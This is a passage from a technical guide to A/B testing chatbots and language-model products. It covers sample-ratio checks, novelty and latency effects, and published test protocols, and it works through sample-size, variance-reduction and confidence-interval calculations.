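Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a case in which missing users reversed the result. The news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards on its page from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. But the group sizes did not match the plan, because some users had clicked through the extra cards so much that a bot filter removed them. With those users restored, engagement had risen. A chatbot company could easily filter out its heaviest users in the same way, since they may send hundreds of messages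 a day.

According to Microsoft, about 6% of its A/B tests fail the check, and the company withholds a test's results until it passes. To find the cause, its analysts look for a mismatch in only one segment, such as a single browser, and repeat the check on all assigned users to see whether the rule for counting exposure caused the mismatch. eBay runs hundreds of tests on any given day. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system there that checks group sizes while a test is still running. To limit false alarms, the system uses sequential analysis, a family of methods designed for repeated looks at accumulating data.

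### Novelty effects

People may use a new version more at first only because it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) distinguishes this novelty effect, which fades, from the primacy effect, in which the benefit grows as users get used to a change. A short test overstates the lasting gain when there is a novelty effect and understates it when there is a primacy effect.

Plotting the lift against the number of days since each user first met the new version can reveal either effect. Plotting it by calendar date can mislead, because the fresh curiosity of people who join on the sixth day hides the fading interest of those who joined on the first. Comparing new users with returning ones also helps. New users have never seen the old version, so if the lift starts high among returning users and sinks towards the new users' level, novelty is the likely reason.

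*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a language-model platform, gives such a breakdown for a "relational" persona over 18 days. The persona increased total session time by 9.3% in the first six days, 6.4% in the next six and 2.6% in the last six. A team that stopped after six days would have reported a lift more than three times as large as that of the last six days. But the effects on the number of sessions and the variety of users' requests grew over the same period, so interest in the persona did not simply wear off. Users seem to have come more often and stayed for less time, and whether that counts as a win depends on the metric the team chose beforehand.

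Most practitioners who took part in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) thought novelty effects were common, but some doubted that they would often change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data. A team that does this should still include users from those days in the average, because it would otherwise leave out people who tried the new version on the first day and left.

Retention-type metrics have the opposite problem. Participants reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only about 15% of it has appeared by day seven. Chatbots may behave differently, but Chai's thirty-day test also suggests slow growth. Irvine and colleagues found that the lift in retention rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so it grew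 about as much between days 1 and 5 as between days 6 and 30.

### Speed is part of the treatment

An A/B test measures the effect of a model's speed along with that of its text. Irvine and colleagues estimated the effect of speed by adding artificial delays to Chai's replies. One extra second cut mean conversation length by 3.01%, and two seconds cut it by 6.10%. The researchers give no margin of error for either figure, so the effect of a single second is only roughly known, but the loss roughly doubled when the delay did, which makes it more believable.

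Each extra second of delay shortens conversations by about 3%, which can cancel a real improvement. Suppose a new model's replies would lengthen conversations by 4% at equal speed, but the model takes 1.5 seconds longer to respond. The test would show a change of about −0.7%, and the team might conclude that the writing was no better. A third arm, which gets the old model with an artificial delay that matches the new one, can separate the two effects. Comparing the new model with the slowed old model gives the effect of the text, and comparing the two old-model arms gives the effect of speed.

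Chai faced this trade-off when it decided how many draft replies its reward model should choose from. Drafting eight instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and drafting sixteen by 13.6%, but each doubling also doubled the computing cost. The team stayed with four as a compromise between quality, cost and delay. A company should also check that it can match the test's speed after launch, because a model that answers quickly for a tenth of the users may slow down when it serves all of them.

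### Three published protocols

MILABOT was the University of Montreal's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots that people spoke to through Alexa devices. For each turn, 22 programs could propose replies, and a selection policy chose one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) reports three A/B tests comparing several such policies. The software picked a policy at random at the start of each conversation, and the user could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

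The team ran all the policies in a test at the same time because its audience kept changing. Children talked to the bot during the summer holidays, more adults did once school began, and users who had tried rival bots came with different expectations. The team also discarded scores from anyone who had rated the bot before, because a good first experience might raise the second score and people who return may simply have more time for chatbots. Since each person counted only once, the ratings were almost as clean as if the team had assigned policies by user. But discarding repeat scores meant the tests could not show which policy brought people back.

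The average scores, with 95% margins, were:

| Policy | What it learned from | 29 July – 6 August | 6 – 15 August | 15 – 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evibot + Alicebot | Nothing (fixed rule) | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |
| Supervised AMT | Crowdworkers' ratings | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
| Supervised AMT Learned Reward | Crowdworkers' ratings, then predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | Recorded user scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
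| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Predicted user scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
| Q-learning AMT | Simulated conversations | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

Serban and colleagues report that Q-learning AMT was significantly better than every other policy in the first test, but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The usual two-sided interval for Q-learning AMT's lead over the fixed rule, 0.29 ± 0.30, just includes zero. In the second test Q-learning AMT fell behind Off-policy REINFORCE, and in the third the two were level. Weighting the three results by their precision gives a difference of −0.01 ± 0.13 points between these two policies. Serban and colleagues suggest that adults were less tolerant of Q-learning AMT's riskier replies than children had been. They may be right, but chance explains the reversal about as well.

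The number of ratings in the later tests is also uncertain, because the 2017 report and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) give conflicting counts. The margins of error are consistent with about 600 ratings per policy in the second test and about 300 in the third.

The table also shows why the arms had to run at the same time. Q-learning AMT's average dropped by 0.23 between the first test and the second, more than the 0.14 gap between the two policies in the second. If the team had tested one policy each week, it could not have told a change of policy from a change of audience. Its comparison of 3.15 with 2.92, the semi-final average for all teams, has the same problem, because 3.15 is the score of the best of six policies in one week and 2.92 is an average over the whole stage. The tests themselves were also biased, because the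 team ignored conversations without a score and, as it acknowledged, the people who gave none were probably less satisfied.

Chai tested new chatbots in two stages. In the first, a sample of new and existing users talked to either the current chatbot or the new one, and Chai compared mean conversation length. This stage lasted twelve hours, or longer if an arm had fewer than 20,000 conversations by then. Versions that beat the previous record went on to a second stage, in which Chai assigned at least 10,000 new users to each arm and followed them for thirty days. Users kept the same underlying chatbot throughout but could talk to as many of the app's characters as they liked.

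The design saves time because a company can screen many ideas in a day and run the slow test on only a few. Its weakness is the screen, which uses a metric that ranked Chai's reward models differently from retention. The screen also lasts only twelve hours, so the sample favours people who are awake and chatting then, and novelty has no time to wear off.

Meta tested every model update, and promising changes to its training methods, in a single stage. Nie and colleagues usually gave each arm 10% of traffic to balance speed of development, risk and statistical power, and read the results after seven days. A week covers each weekday once and is long enough to measure how many days people were active, but it gives little evidence of whether they will still be using the chatbot a month later. In the small tests before launch, the team also used a fixed set of characters so that a popular new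 character could not distort the result.

Meta's updates often combined several changes. Its tenth version could send pictures without being asked, and engagement breadth rose by 2.1%, but the version also contained other improvements, so the test cannot show how much of the increase came from the pictures. To measure the effect of a single change, the team held the rest constant. In one test, two models started from the same point and differed only in whether their training prompts came from recent or older traffic. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher for the model trained on recent prompts.

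### What to settle before the start

Before the first user enters the test, the team should write down the unit of assignment, who is eligible, the share of users assigned to each version, the event that counts as exposure, the primary metric and its guardrails, the number of users and the end date. Most of these decisions lose their value if the team makes them after seeing the data.

The end date is the hardest to keep, because results arrive daily and it is tempting to stop at a promising one. If the two versions are identical and the team checks at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as P falls below 0.05, its chance of declaring a winner is about 19% instead of 5%. The team can avoid this by testing for a winner only once, at the end, or by using a sequential method that adjusts for the repeated checks. It should still be able to stop early for harm, such as a collapse in a guardrail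 metric, but with a stricter threshold, such as P below 0.001, so that ordinary fluctuations do not end the test.

Extending a test is safe if the reason has nothing to do with the result, as with Chai's rule of waiting for 20,000 conversations. It isn't safe to run a test for another week because P is 0.08. The MILABOT team added a third test because the second had surprised them, but they reported each test separately, so readers can see all three results.

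The team also has to decide what to tell users. People who spoke to MILABOT heard at the start that they were talking to an Alexa Prize socialbot, but not which policy they had been assigned. In describing their methods, neither Irvine and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues say what they told their users. Both arms should get the same message. If only the test arm sees a banner announcing a smarter model, some of the lift may come from raised expectations rather than the model.

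Telling users nothing about testing is a problem in a companion app, where they may be attached to a character whose manner changes overnight. Before assigning users, the company can show everyone a general notice that it tries out different versions, without revealing which arm they will be in. People who object can then opt out before they are assigned. If users can switch versions during the test, the arms no longer consist of random users, and the company ends up comparing people who chose the new version with people who did not.

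## How many users a test needs

A test with too few users will probably miss a real improvement, but using more than necessary wastes traffic. The team can calculate a suitable number before the test starts if it knows how much users differ from one another and decides how small a difference it wants to detect.

### The formula

For a comparison of two averages, with the same number of users in each arm, the formula is

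n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of users per arm, σ is the standard deviation of the metric among users, and δ is the smallest true difference the team wants to find, in the same units as σ. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the usual 80% power.

The derivation starts from the standard error of the difference between the arms. Each arm contributes σ²/n to the variance of that difference, so the standard error is σ√(2/n). A result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time, and the power would be only 50%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true difference therefore has to be another 0.84 standard errors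 above the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample-size formula. The line above also gives the minimum detectable effect of a test whose size is already fixed.

Since 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7, many practitioners remember the formula as n ≈ 16σ²/δ². In the example from the first section, users sent an average of 20 messages a week with a standard deviation of 30, and a test with 10,000 users per arm had only 56% power to find a lift of 4.5%, or 0.9 messages. For 80% power, it would need 15.7 × 30² / 0.9², or about 17,400 users per arm. To find a lift of 1%, or 0.2 messages, it would need about 353,000. Because δ is squared, finding a difference half as large takes four times as many users. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and takes about a third more users.

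A company with a million weekly users could run only one test with 353,000 users per arm at a time. Websites avoid this limit by putting each person in many tests at once, but Li and colleagues note that this works only if the changes affect independent parts of the product. A user can be in a test of a new menu and a test of a new model at the same time, but two models cannot both write the same reply.

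### Retention

Retention is simpler because each user either comes back or doesn't. If a share p of users come back, the variance is p(1 − p), so the team needs no separate estimate of σ. The two arms have slightly different variances, and their sum takes the place of 2σ²:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Assume that 10% of new users are active on day 30 with the current version, and that the team wants to find a lift of 5%, which would raise retention to 10.5%. The variances are 0.090 and 0.094, the difference is 0.005, and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.184 / 0.005², about 58,000 users per arm. Other lifts from the same 10% baseline need these numbers:

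| Lift in retention | Retention in the test arm | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 14,700 |
| 5% | 10.5% | 58,000 |
| 2% | 10.2% | 356,000 |
| 1% | 10.1% | 1,420,000 |

The minimum detectable effect is a lift of about 12% with 10,000 users per arm and about 17% with 5,000. Chai's thirty-day tests had at least 10,000 users per arm. The smallest of the three retention lifts that Irvine and colleagues reported was 12.1% ± 4.4. If 4.4 is a standard error, as its size suggests, the minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 4.4, or about 12%, so the test was just large enough to detect the lifts it found. A version that improved retention by 5% would have produced a significant result only about one time in five.

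A test that needs more users takes longer to run. An app that gains 4,000 new users a day needs 29 days to fill two arms of 58,000, then another 30 days to measure day-30 retention for the last users to join, or about two months in all. The number of users needed also depends on the baseline rate. Detecting a relative lift of 5% takes about 26,000 users per arm if day-30 retention is 20%, but about 122,000 if it is 5%. Comparing the rates of events that happen to one user in thousands, as many serious harms do, takes even more users.

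The company can expose fewer people to the new version by making the control arm larger. If the control arm is nine times as large as the test arm, finding the 5% lift takes about 33,000 users in the test arm and 294,000 in the control arm. That is a reasonable tradeoff when the new version is risky and traffic is plentiful. Enlarging the control arm can reduce the test arm by only about half, because the uncertainty in the test arm's own average remains.

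### Votes and ratings

In a side-by-side comparison, there is only one sample, which the team compares with a fixed 50%. The factor 2 therefore drops out, and the variance of a vote is close to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

Telling a win rate of 52% from 50% takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.02², or 4,900 independent votes. Telling 55% from 50% takes 784. Ties don't count towards these numbers, so if one vote in five is a tie, the team has to collect about 6,100 votes to get 4,900 decided ones.

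Improvements from one version to the next are often this small. According to Nie and colleagues, paid raters preferred Meta's pre-launch versions to their immediate predecessors in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. It takes about 3,100 votes to distinguish a true win rate of 52.5% from 50%, and about 490,000 to distinguish one of 50.2%. Every version scored above 50%, which is some evidence of steady progress, but the smallest gain is indistinguishable from none.

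Researchers who build language systems have often ignored this arithmetic. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people would give a significant result more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. The paper also examines 117 comparisons, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, in which people rated both a new system and the best existing one. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of these comparisons, and the most common number of raters per item was three.

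To estimate the power of that typical design, they simulated it using spreads taken from several large sets of ratings. The simulation let some raters be stricter than others and some items be easier than others, because treating raters as identical would overstate the power. At the spread in most of the data sets, three raters and 100 items were enough only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, far more than the usual difference between two versions of a good chatbot. Even at the lowest spread, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more raters for each of the 100 items.

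*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of how people evaluate machine-written summaries, found that a test with 100 summaries had about a 20% chance (a power of 0.20) of detecting a difference of one to two points between two systems on its measure. With 500 summaries, the chance was about 50%. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that the median human evaluation uses 100 texts. Most papers also treat the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, which according to the survey lowers the power further. Live tests usually have far more people, but some are still too small.

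### A null result from the Alexa Prize

A test that finds no difference may have been too small. *Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the 2018 Alexa Prize. The Czech Technical University in Prague entered a bot that opened every conversation with small talk, asking users their name, how they were and what their hobbies were. The team expected a longer opening to lead to longer conversations, so it wrote a second version that added five topics, such as family, holiday plans and pets. From 1 to 7 July, each version received half of the traffic, and the team counted only the conversations that users had rated.

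| | Three opening topics | Eight opening topics |
|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 906 | 883 |
| Average rating | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| Median duration (min:s) | 2:54 | 2:55 |
| 90th percentile of duration (min:s) | 13:18 | 13:18 |
| Average number of turns | 13.1 | 13.1 |

The team concluded that its hypothesis had failed and kept the short opening. The smallest difference the test could have detected depends on the spread of the ratings. Pichl and colleagues do not report the spread, so any estimate has to assume one. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, paid raters' scores on a five-point scale had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3. Members of the public talking to a free bot probably disagree more than paid raters do, so a fair assumption is 1.4, the standard deviation if all five ratings are equally common.

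The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 × √(1/906 + 1/883), about 0.066 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 0.19 points. With a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1.4, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.11 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the longer opening runs from about −0.15 to +0.11. The extra questions are therefore unlikely to have raised the rating by much more than a tenth of a point, but the test can't show whether they produced a smaller gain.

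However, the hypothesis was about length, and the test had less power to detect a change in that. If the number of turns had a standard deviation of 13, equal to its average, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.7 turns, a lift of 13%. The real minimum was probably higher, because the 90th percentile of duration was 4.6 times the median, compared with 3.3 times in an exponential distribution, where the standard deviation equals the average. The close match in every row still makes a large effect on length unlikely. Half of the rated conversations ended within three minutes, so many users may have left before they reached the added questions.

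None of these calculations uses the observed difference between the arms. Card and colleagues advise against calculating a test's power from its own result. With that method, a test that found nearly no difference would appear to have had nearly no power, however many users it included.

The same team ran larger tests and treated small differences as real effects. One tested whether the bot should restate the user's message before answering. The average rating was 3.53 from 3,681 conversations with restating and 3.49 from 3,730 without, and Pichl and colleagues concluded that restating raises ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the gap of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.033, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time. The gap would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.9. The team also concluded that fewer pieces of trivia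 in a row gave better ratings, from averages of 3.47, 3.44 and 3.42 with about 1,500 to 1,600 conversations each, but the largest gap there is about one standard error. Detecting a true difference of 0.04 points would take about 19,000 rated conversations per arm.

### Several conversations from one user

The calculations for Alquist treat every conversation as independent, although some may come from the same person. Two conversations with one user give the team less information than two conversations with different users, because a talkative person is talkative in both, and someone who gives everything five stars will do so whichever version they get. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives an example from websites, where people with broadband get faster page loads on every visit than people on dial-up.

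If a test assigns versions by user and each user has m conversations, the variance of an arm's average is larger than it would be with independent conversations by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same user. It is 0 if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 1 if all of a user's conversations have the same outcome. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one user's m outcomes. Their individual variances add up to mσ², and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of that user's average, which is σ²/m times the design effect.

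Suppose 1,000 users in each arm have ten conversations each, and the correlation between conversations from the same user, ρ, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the variance is 3.7 times larger than it would be if the conversations were independent. The 10,000 conversations in each arm carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.9, and will find a significant difference between two identical versions about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

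Collecting more conversations from the same users soon adds little. At ρ = 0.3, ten conversations from one user carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred carry as much as 3.3, and the limit is 1/ρ, or 3.33. A longer test therefore gains power mainly from new users and more slowly from repeat visits. Uneven use reduces power further, because heavy users count for more in the average. If users average ten conversations each with a standard deviation of ten, the design effect is 6.7, compared with 3.7 if every user has exactly ten.

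The simplest way to handle multiple conversations from the same user is to summarize each user's activity as one number, such as total messages in the week, and count users rather than conversations in the sample-size formula. This also suits metrics that divide by the number of users assigned to the arm. A team that prefers a conversation-level metric needs a standard error that groups conversations by user.

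Irvine and colleagues define mean conversation length as an average over independent conversations, but a Chai user can talk to several characters in one evening. If their margins of error assume independence, they are too narrow, though probably not by much for a twelve-hour test. With two conversations per user and a within-user correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.3 and the margins should be 14% wider.

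Paid raters create the same problem. For each side-by-side comparison of two models, Smith and colleagues collected an average of 231 votes, typically six per conversation with one worker. If the votes were independent, that would be enough to distinguish a win rate of about 59% from 50%. At ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 92 independent votes, enough to distinguish only about 65% from 50%. One comparison was between the 2.7-billion- and 90-million-parameter versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's open-domain chatbot. The larger model won 48% to 51% of the votes, depending on the question. These results are consistent with the models being equally good or with either having a moderate advantage.

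### Very long conversations

The formula requires a value for σ, which can be very large for conversation length. On Chai's app, one conversation in a thousand had more than 5,000 messages, and these long conversations alone put the standard deviation at about 150 messages or more. An arm with 20,000 conversations would have about 20 that long, give or take four or five by chance. Each adds at least a quarter of a message to the arm's average, so a few more of them in one arm by chance can look like a lift.

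Irvine and colleagues describe conversation lengths with a power law. If it held for arbitrarily long conversations, σ would be infinite. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) examined a similar long tail in the value of users' purchases and found that the top 0.01% of users dominated the variance. The researchers simulated thousands of A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version, so every significant result is a false alarm. They found false alarms in 2% to 4% of the tests instead of the expected 5%. A huge purchase increases both the difference between the arms and the estimated standard error, which makes the test too conservative. With 5% to 10% of traffic, the test's chance of detecting a real effect was negligible.

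Capping conversation length makes the metric less variable. The team picks a limit, such as 100 messages, and counts every longer conversation as 100, instead of leaving it out of the average as Chai did. Suppose conversations average 45 messages with a standard deviation of 300 before capping, and 20 with a standard deviation of 25 after it. Detecting a 5% increase in the average takes about 279,000 independent conversations per arm without the cap and about 9,800 with it.

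Part of that gain comes from changing what the test measures. A version that extends the conversations of devoted users from 600 messages to 900 has no effect on the capped average. If the new version lengthens all conversations by 5%, the capped average rises by less than 5%, which offsets some of the gain. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) used simulations with one million to 20 million users to look for the best limit. Capping gave much smaller errors than leaving the data alone, but the best limit depended on the size of the test and on the true lift, because a larger lift often puts more real information into the tail. No limit is right for every test, and the team doesn't know the true lift beforehand. It should set the limit from past data before the test starts, use the same limit in both arms, and report the uncapped average as well.

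Capping also makes the formula more reliable, because the formula assumes that the arms' averages follow a normal distribution. A team that doubts this assumption can estimate the power by simulation, much as Card and colleagues suggest for ratings. The team takes last month's logs, splits the users at random into two arms, adds the lift it hopes to find to one arm, and runs its usual analysis. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power.

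### Using what users did before the test

Much of the variation among users has nothing to do with the test. Someone who sent 200 messages last week will probably send many this week with either version. The usual way to remove this predictable variation is CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data". Deng, Xu and colleagues introduced it at Microsoft's search engine Bing in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*.

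The method replaces each user's result Y with

Y − θ (X − average of X)

where X is the same user's figure from before the test and the average covers both arms. The number θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. It is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X, and it gives the adjusted figures the smallest possible variance. That variance is the original one multiplied by

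1 − ρ²

where ρ is now the correlation between what users did before the test and what they did during it. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, 0.7 removes about half and 0.9 removes 81%. Deng and colleagues report a reduction of about 50% at Bing, which gave the same power with half the users or in half the time.

In the example with 10,000 users per arm, the test arm averaged 20.9 messages and the control arm 20.0. If the test arm had already averaged 20.4 messages in the week before the test, against 20.0 in the control arm, and θ and ρ are both 0.7, CUPED subtracts 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 from the difference of 0.9, which leaves 0.62 messages. The standard error shrinks from 0.42 to 0.30, so the minimum detectable effect falls from a lift of about 6% to about 4%. The number of users needed to find a lift of 4.5% drops from 17,400 per arm to about 8,900.

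The adjustment does not favour either version, because random assignment makes X the same in both arms on average, as long as the team takes X from before each user's first contact with the test, when the new version cannot have affected it. If the team used the number of messages on the first day of the test instead, the adjustment would subtract part of the effect the team is trying to measure.

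In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the ways companies calculate θ. The simplest method, estimating a single θ from all users together, can increase the standard error when the new version affects heavy and light users differently and the arms are unequal in size. In about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, this method more than tripled the standard error compared with no adjustment. They recommend estimating a separate θ for each arm, which avoids the problem in large samples.

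CUPED cannot help with brand-new users, because X, the number of messages they sent before the test, is zero for all of them and predicts nothing. The correlation is effectively zero, so the factor 1 − ρ² is 1. If the team knows a new user's country, device or the advertisement that brought them in, it can use those facts in the same way, but they usually predict little about how much a person will chat. In a test with both new and returning users, only the returning users' share of the variance shrinks. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments lack earlier data or have data unrelated to the metric, and in those cases uses averages that are less sensitive to extreme values.

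*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) extends CUPED to data collected during the test, which can reduce the variance much further. The new version must have almost no effect on the added data, and such data are difficult to find when it writes every reply the user reads. These methods therefore do little for day-30 retention of new users, the metric in Chai's thirty-day tests. Each user's value is either 0 or 1, so capping does nothing, and new users have no earlier behaviour to subtract. To detect a smaller lift in this metric, a company has to enrol more people.

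## Analysing the result

When a test ends, the team has an average for each arm. The team then has to work out how large the lift is, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether chance alone could have produced the lift. Most mistakes at this stage make the new version look better than it is.

### A confidence interval for a lift

In the running example, 10,000 users in each arm sent an average of 20.0 messages a week with the current version and 20.9 with the new one, a lift of 4.5%. Each average has a standard error of 0.3. The interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.73 messages, and dividing both ends by 20 gives a lift of 0.35% to 8.65%. This shortcut ignores the uncertainty in the current version's average, which is as large as the uncertainty in the new version's. If the current version's average is too low by chance, the lift comes out too high.

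The delta method includes this uncertainty by treating the ratio as a straight line over small changes. If T is the test arm's average and C the control arm's, a small error e in T changes T/C by e/C, and the same error in C changes it by about −eT/C². The arms are independent, so the squares of the two contributions add up. With s_T and s_C as the standard errors of the two averages,

standard error of the lift = √(s_T² + (T/C)² s_C²) / C

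In the example, the standard error is √(0.09 + 1.045² × 0.09) / 20, or 2.17%. The 95% interval is 4.5% ± 1.96 × 2.17%, from 0.25% to 8.75%. The correction is tiny here because the lift is small. With a lift of 50%, the shortcut would make the standard error about a fifth too small.

Fieller's method works with the true ratio r directly. If r is the true ratio, then T − rC averages zero over many repetitions of the test, and its variance is s_T² + r² s_C². The interval consists of every r for which the observed T − rC lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Solving for the two end points gives

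r = [TC ± 1.96 √(T² s_C² + C² s_T² − 1.96² s_T² s_C²)] / (C² − 1.96² s_C²)

In the example, TC is 418, the term after the ± sign is 17.0 and the denominator is 399.65. The end points are 1.0034 and 1.0885, so the lift lies between 0.34% and 8.85%.

The two methods differ more when the test is small. With the same averages but only 400 users per arm, each standard error is 1.5. The delta method then gives an interval of −16.8% to +25.8%, and Fieller's method gives −14.8% to +28.4%. Fieller's interval extends further above the estimate than below it because underestimating the control average distorts the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount. Nie and colleagues use Fieller's method at Meta for this reason. Their ninth version changed engagement depth by 1.38%, and the interval extends 4.41 points below that estimate and 4.62 points above it.

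For most A/B tests, the choice between the delta method and Fieller's method matters little. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, simulated 10,000 data sets for each of several kinds of metric and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true change. With 20 users per arm, the delta method's intervals contained it 93% to 94% of the time and Fieller's 94% to 96%. With 200 or more users per arm, both rates were less than a percentage point from 95%. They recommend the delta method because it is simpler.

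Fieller's interval excludes a lift of zero exactly when the ordinary test of the difference is significant, because for r = 1 the two conditions are the same. The delta method can disagree near the threshold. If the new version's average were 20.84, the difference would be significant, but the delta interval would run from −0.05% to 8.45%. Fieller's method also handles a control average close to zero better. Suppose three of 3,000 control users buy a subscription. Their average is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the denominator of Fieller's formula is negative and the interval has no upper limit. This is reasonable, because if the true control rate may be almost zero, the lift may be enormous. The delta method would give a misleading finite interval.

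Metrics such as messages per conversation need one more step, because the team assigned users rather than conversations. Messages per conversation is total messages divided by total conversations, which equals the average number of messages per user divided by the average number of conversations per user. The delta method applies in the same way, with an extra term because users with more conversations tend to send more messages. Averaging each user's own average instead gives a different metric. If one user has a single conversation of 10 messages and another has nine conversations of 30 messages each, the average conversation has 28 messages, while the average of the two users' averages is 20.

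### Comparing the groups that chance created

Random assignment makes two whole arms comparable, but not the groups that users sort themselves into afterwards. *The Wizard of Curiosities* (Vicente, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a feature that users could accept or decline. The assistant competed in the Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge, for programs that talk people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. In the test arm, it offered the user a fun fact at the end of a step, which it never did in the control arm. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

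| Group | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test arm, accepted at least one fact | 526 | 3.94 |
| Test arm, accepted none | 211 | 3.55 |
| Test arm, all | 737 | 3.83 |
| Control arm | 299 | 3.62 |

The fair comparison is between everyone in the test arm and everyone in the control arm, a rule medical researchers call "intention to treat". The test arm's average is (526 × 3.94 + 211 × 3.55) / 737 = 3.83, so the gain is 0.21 points, a lift of 5.8%. Comparing only the people who heard a fact with the control arm gives a gain of 0.32 points, but people who say yes to a fun fact are probably already enjoying themselves, so part of that gain is probably due to their mood. The control arm contains similar people, but they are mixed with people who would have refused, and nobody knows which are which.

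Vicente and colleagues report a headline improvement of 9.7% for conversations with exactly one fact. Those conversations averaged 3.95, which is 11.3% above the average for users who accepted no facts and 9.1% above the control arm, so the 9.7% figure matches neither baseline. They acknowledge a "slight 'selection bias'" and offer the control arm as a neutral reference, but they never compare it with the whole test arm.

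We can also use the test to estimate the effect on people who heard a fact, if we assume that the offer neither pleased nor annoyed those who refused it. The whole gain of 0.21 then came from the 71% who accepted, so their average gain was 0.21 / 0.71, or about 0.29 points. This is close to the naive 0.32, so under this assumption the users' mood inflated the naive estimate only a little. For a launch decision, 0.21 is still the relevant number, because some users will keep refusing after launch.

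Vicente and colleagues give no standard deviation for the ratings. If it was 1.4, as it would be if all five ratings were equally common, the gain has a standard error of 0.096 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.40. The facts probably helped, but the benefit may have been negligible. The real interval is somewhat wider, because the team did not track users and had to treat conversations by the same person as independent.

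The unequal arms, 737 conversations against 299, do not by themselves bias the averages, but they make the standard error about 10% larger than two arms of 518 would. The imbalance is a problem if the team did not intend it, and the paper gives no planned split. The numbers fit a 70/30 plan well (χ² = 0.64, P = 0.42). Under a 50/50 plan, χ² would be 185, and the experiment would fail the group-size check, which would rule out any further analysis.

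The team also discarded conversations with fewer than three turns, to keep only good-quality data. Discarding data after assignment is safe only if the version cannot influence which data are discarded. Here it could, because answering an offer takes a turn. A conversation that would have ended after two turns without the offer might reach three with it, and would then count in the test arm but not in the control arm. If people who leave so soon tend to give low ratings, the rule made the facts look worse than they were. The assistant never offered a fact at the start of a conversation, so the rule probably affected few conversations. A cleaner approach is to log, in both arms, when the assistant makes an offer or would have made one, and to count every conversation that reaches that point.

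### Checking a test while it runs

A single check of a test of two identical versions has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks, about 19% with ten and about 25% with 20. Five independent checks would raise it to 23%, but the increase is smaller because each check includes all the earlier data.

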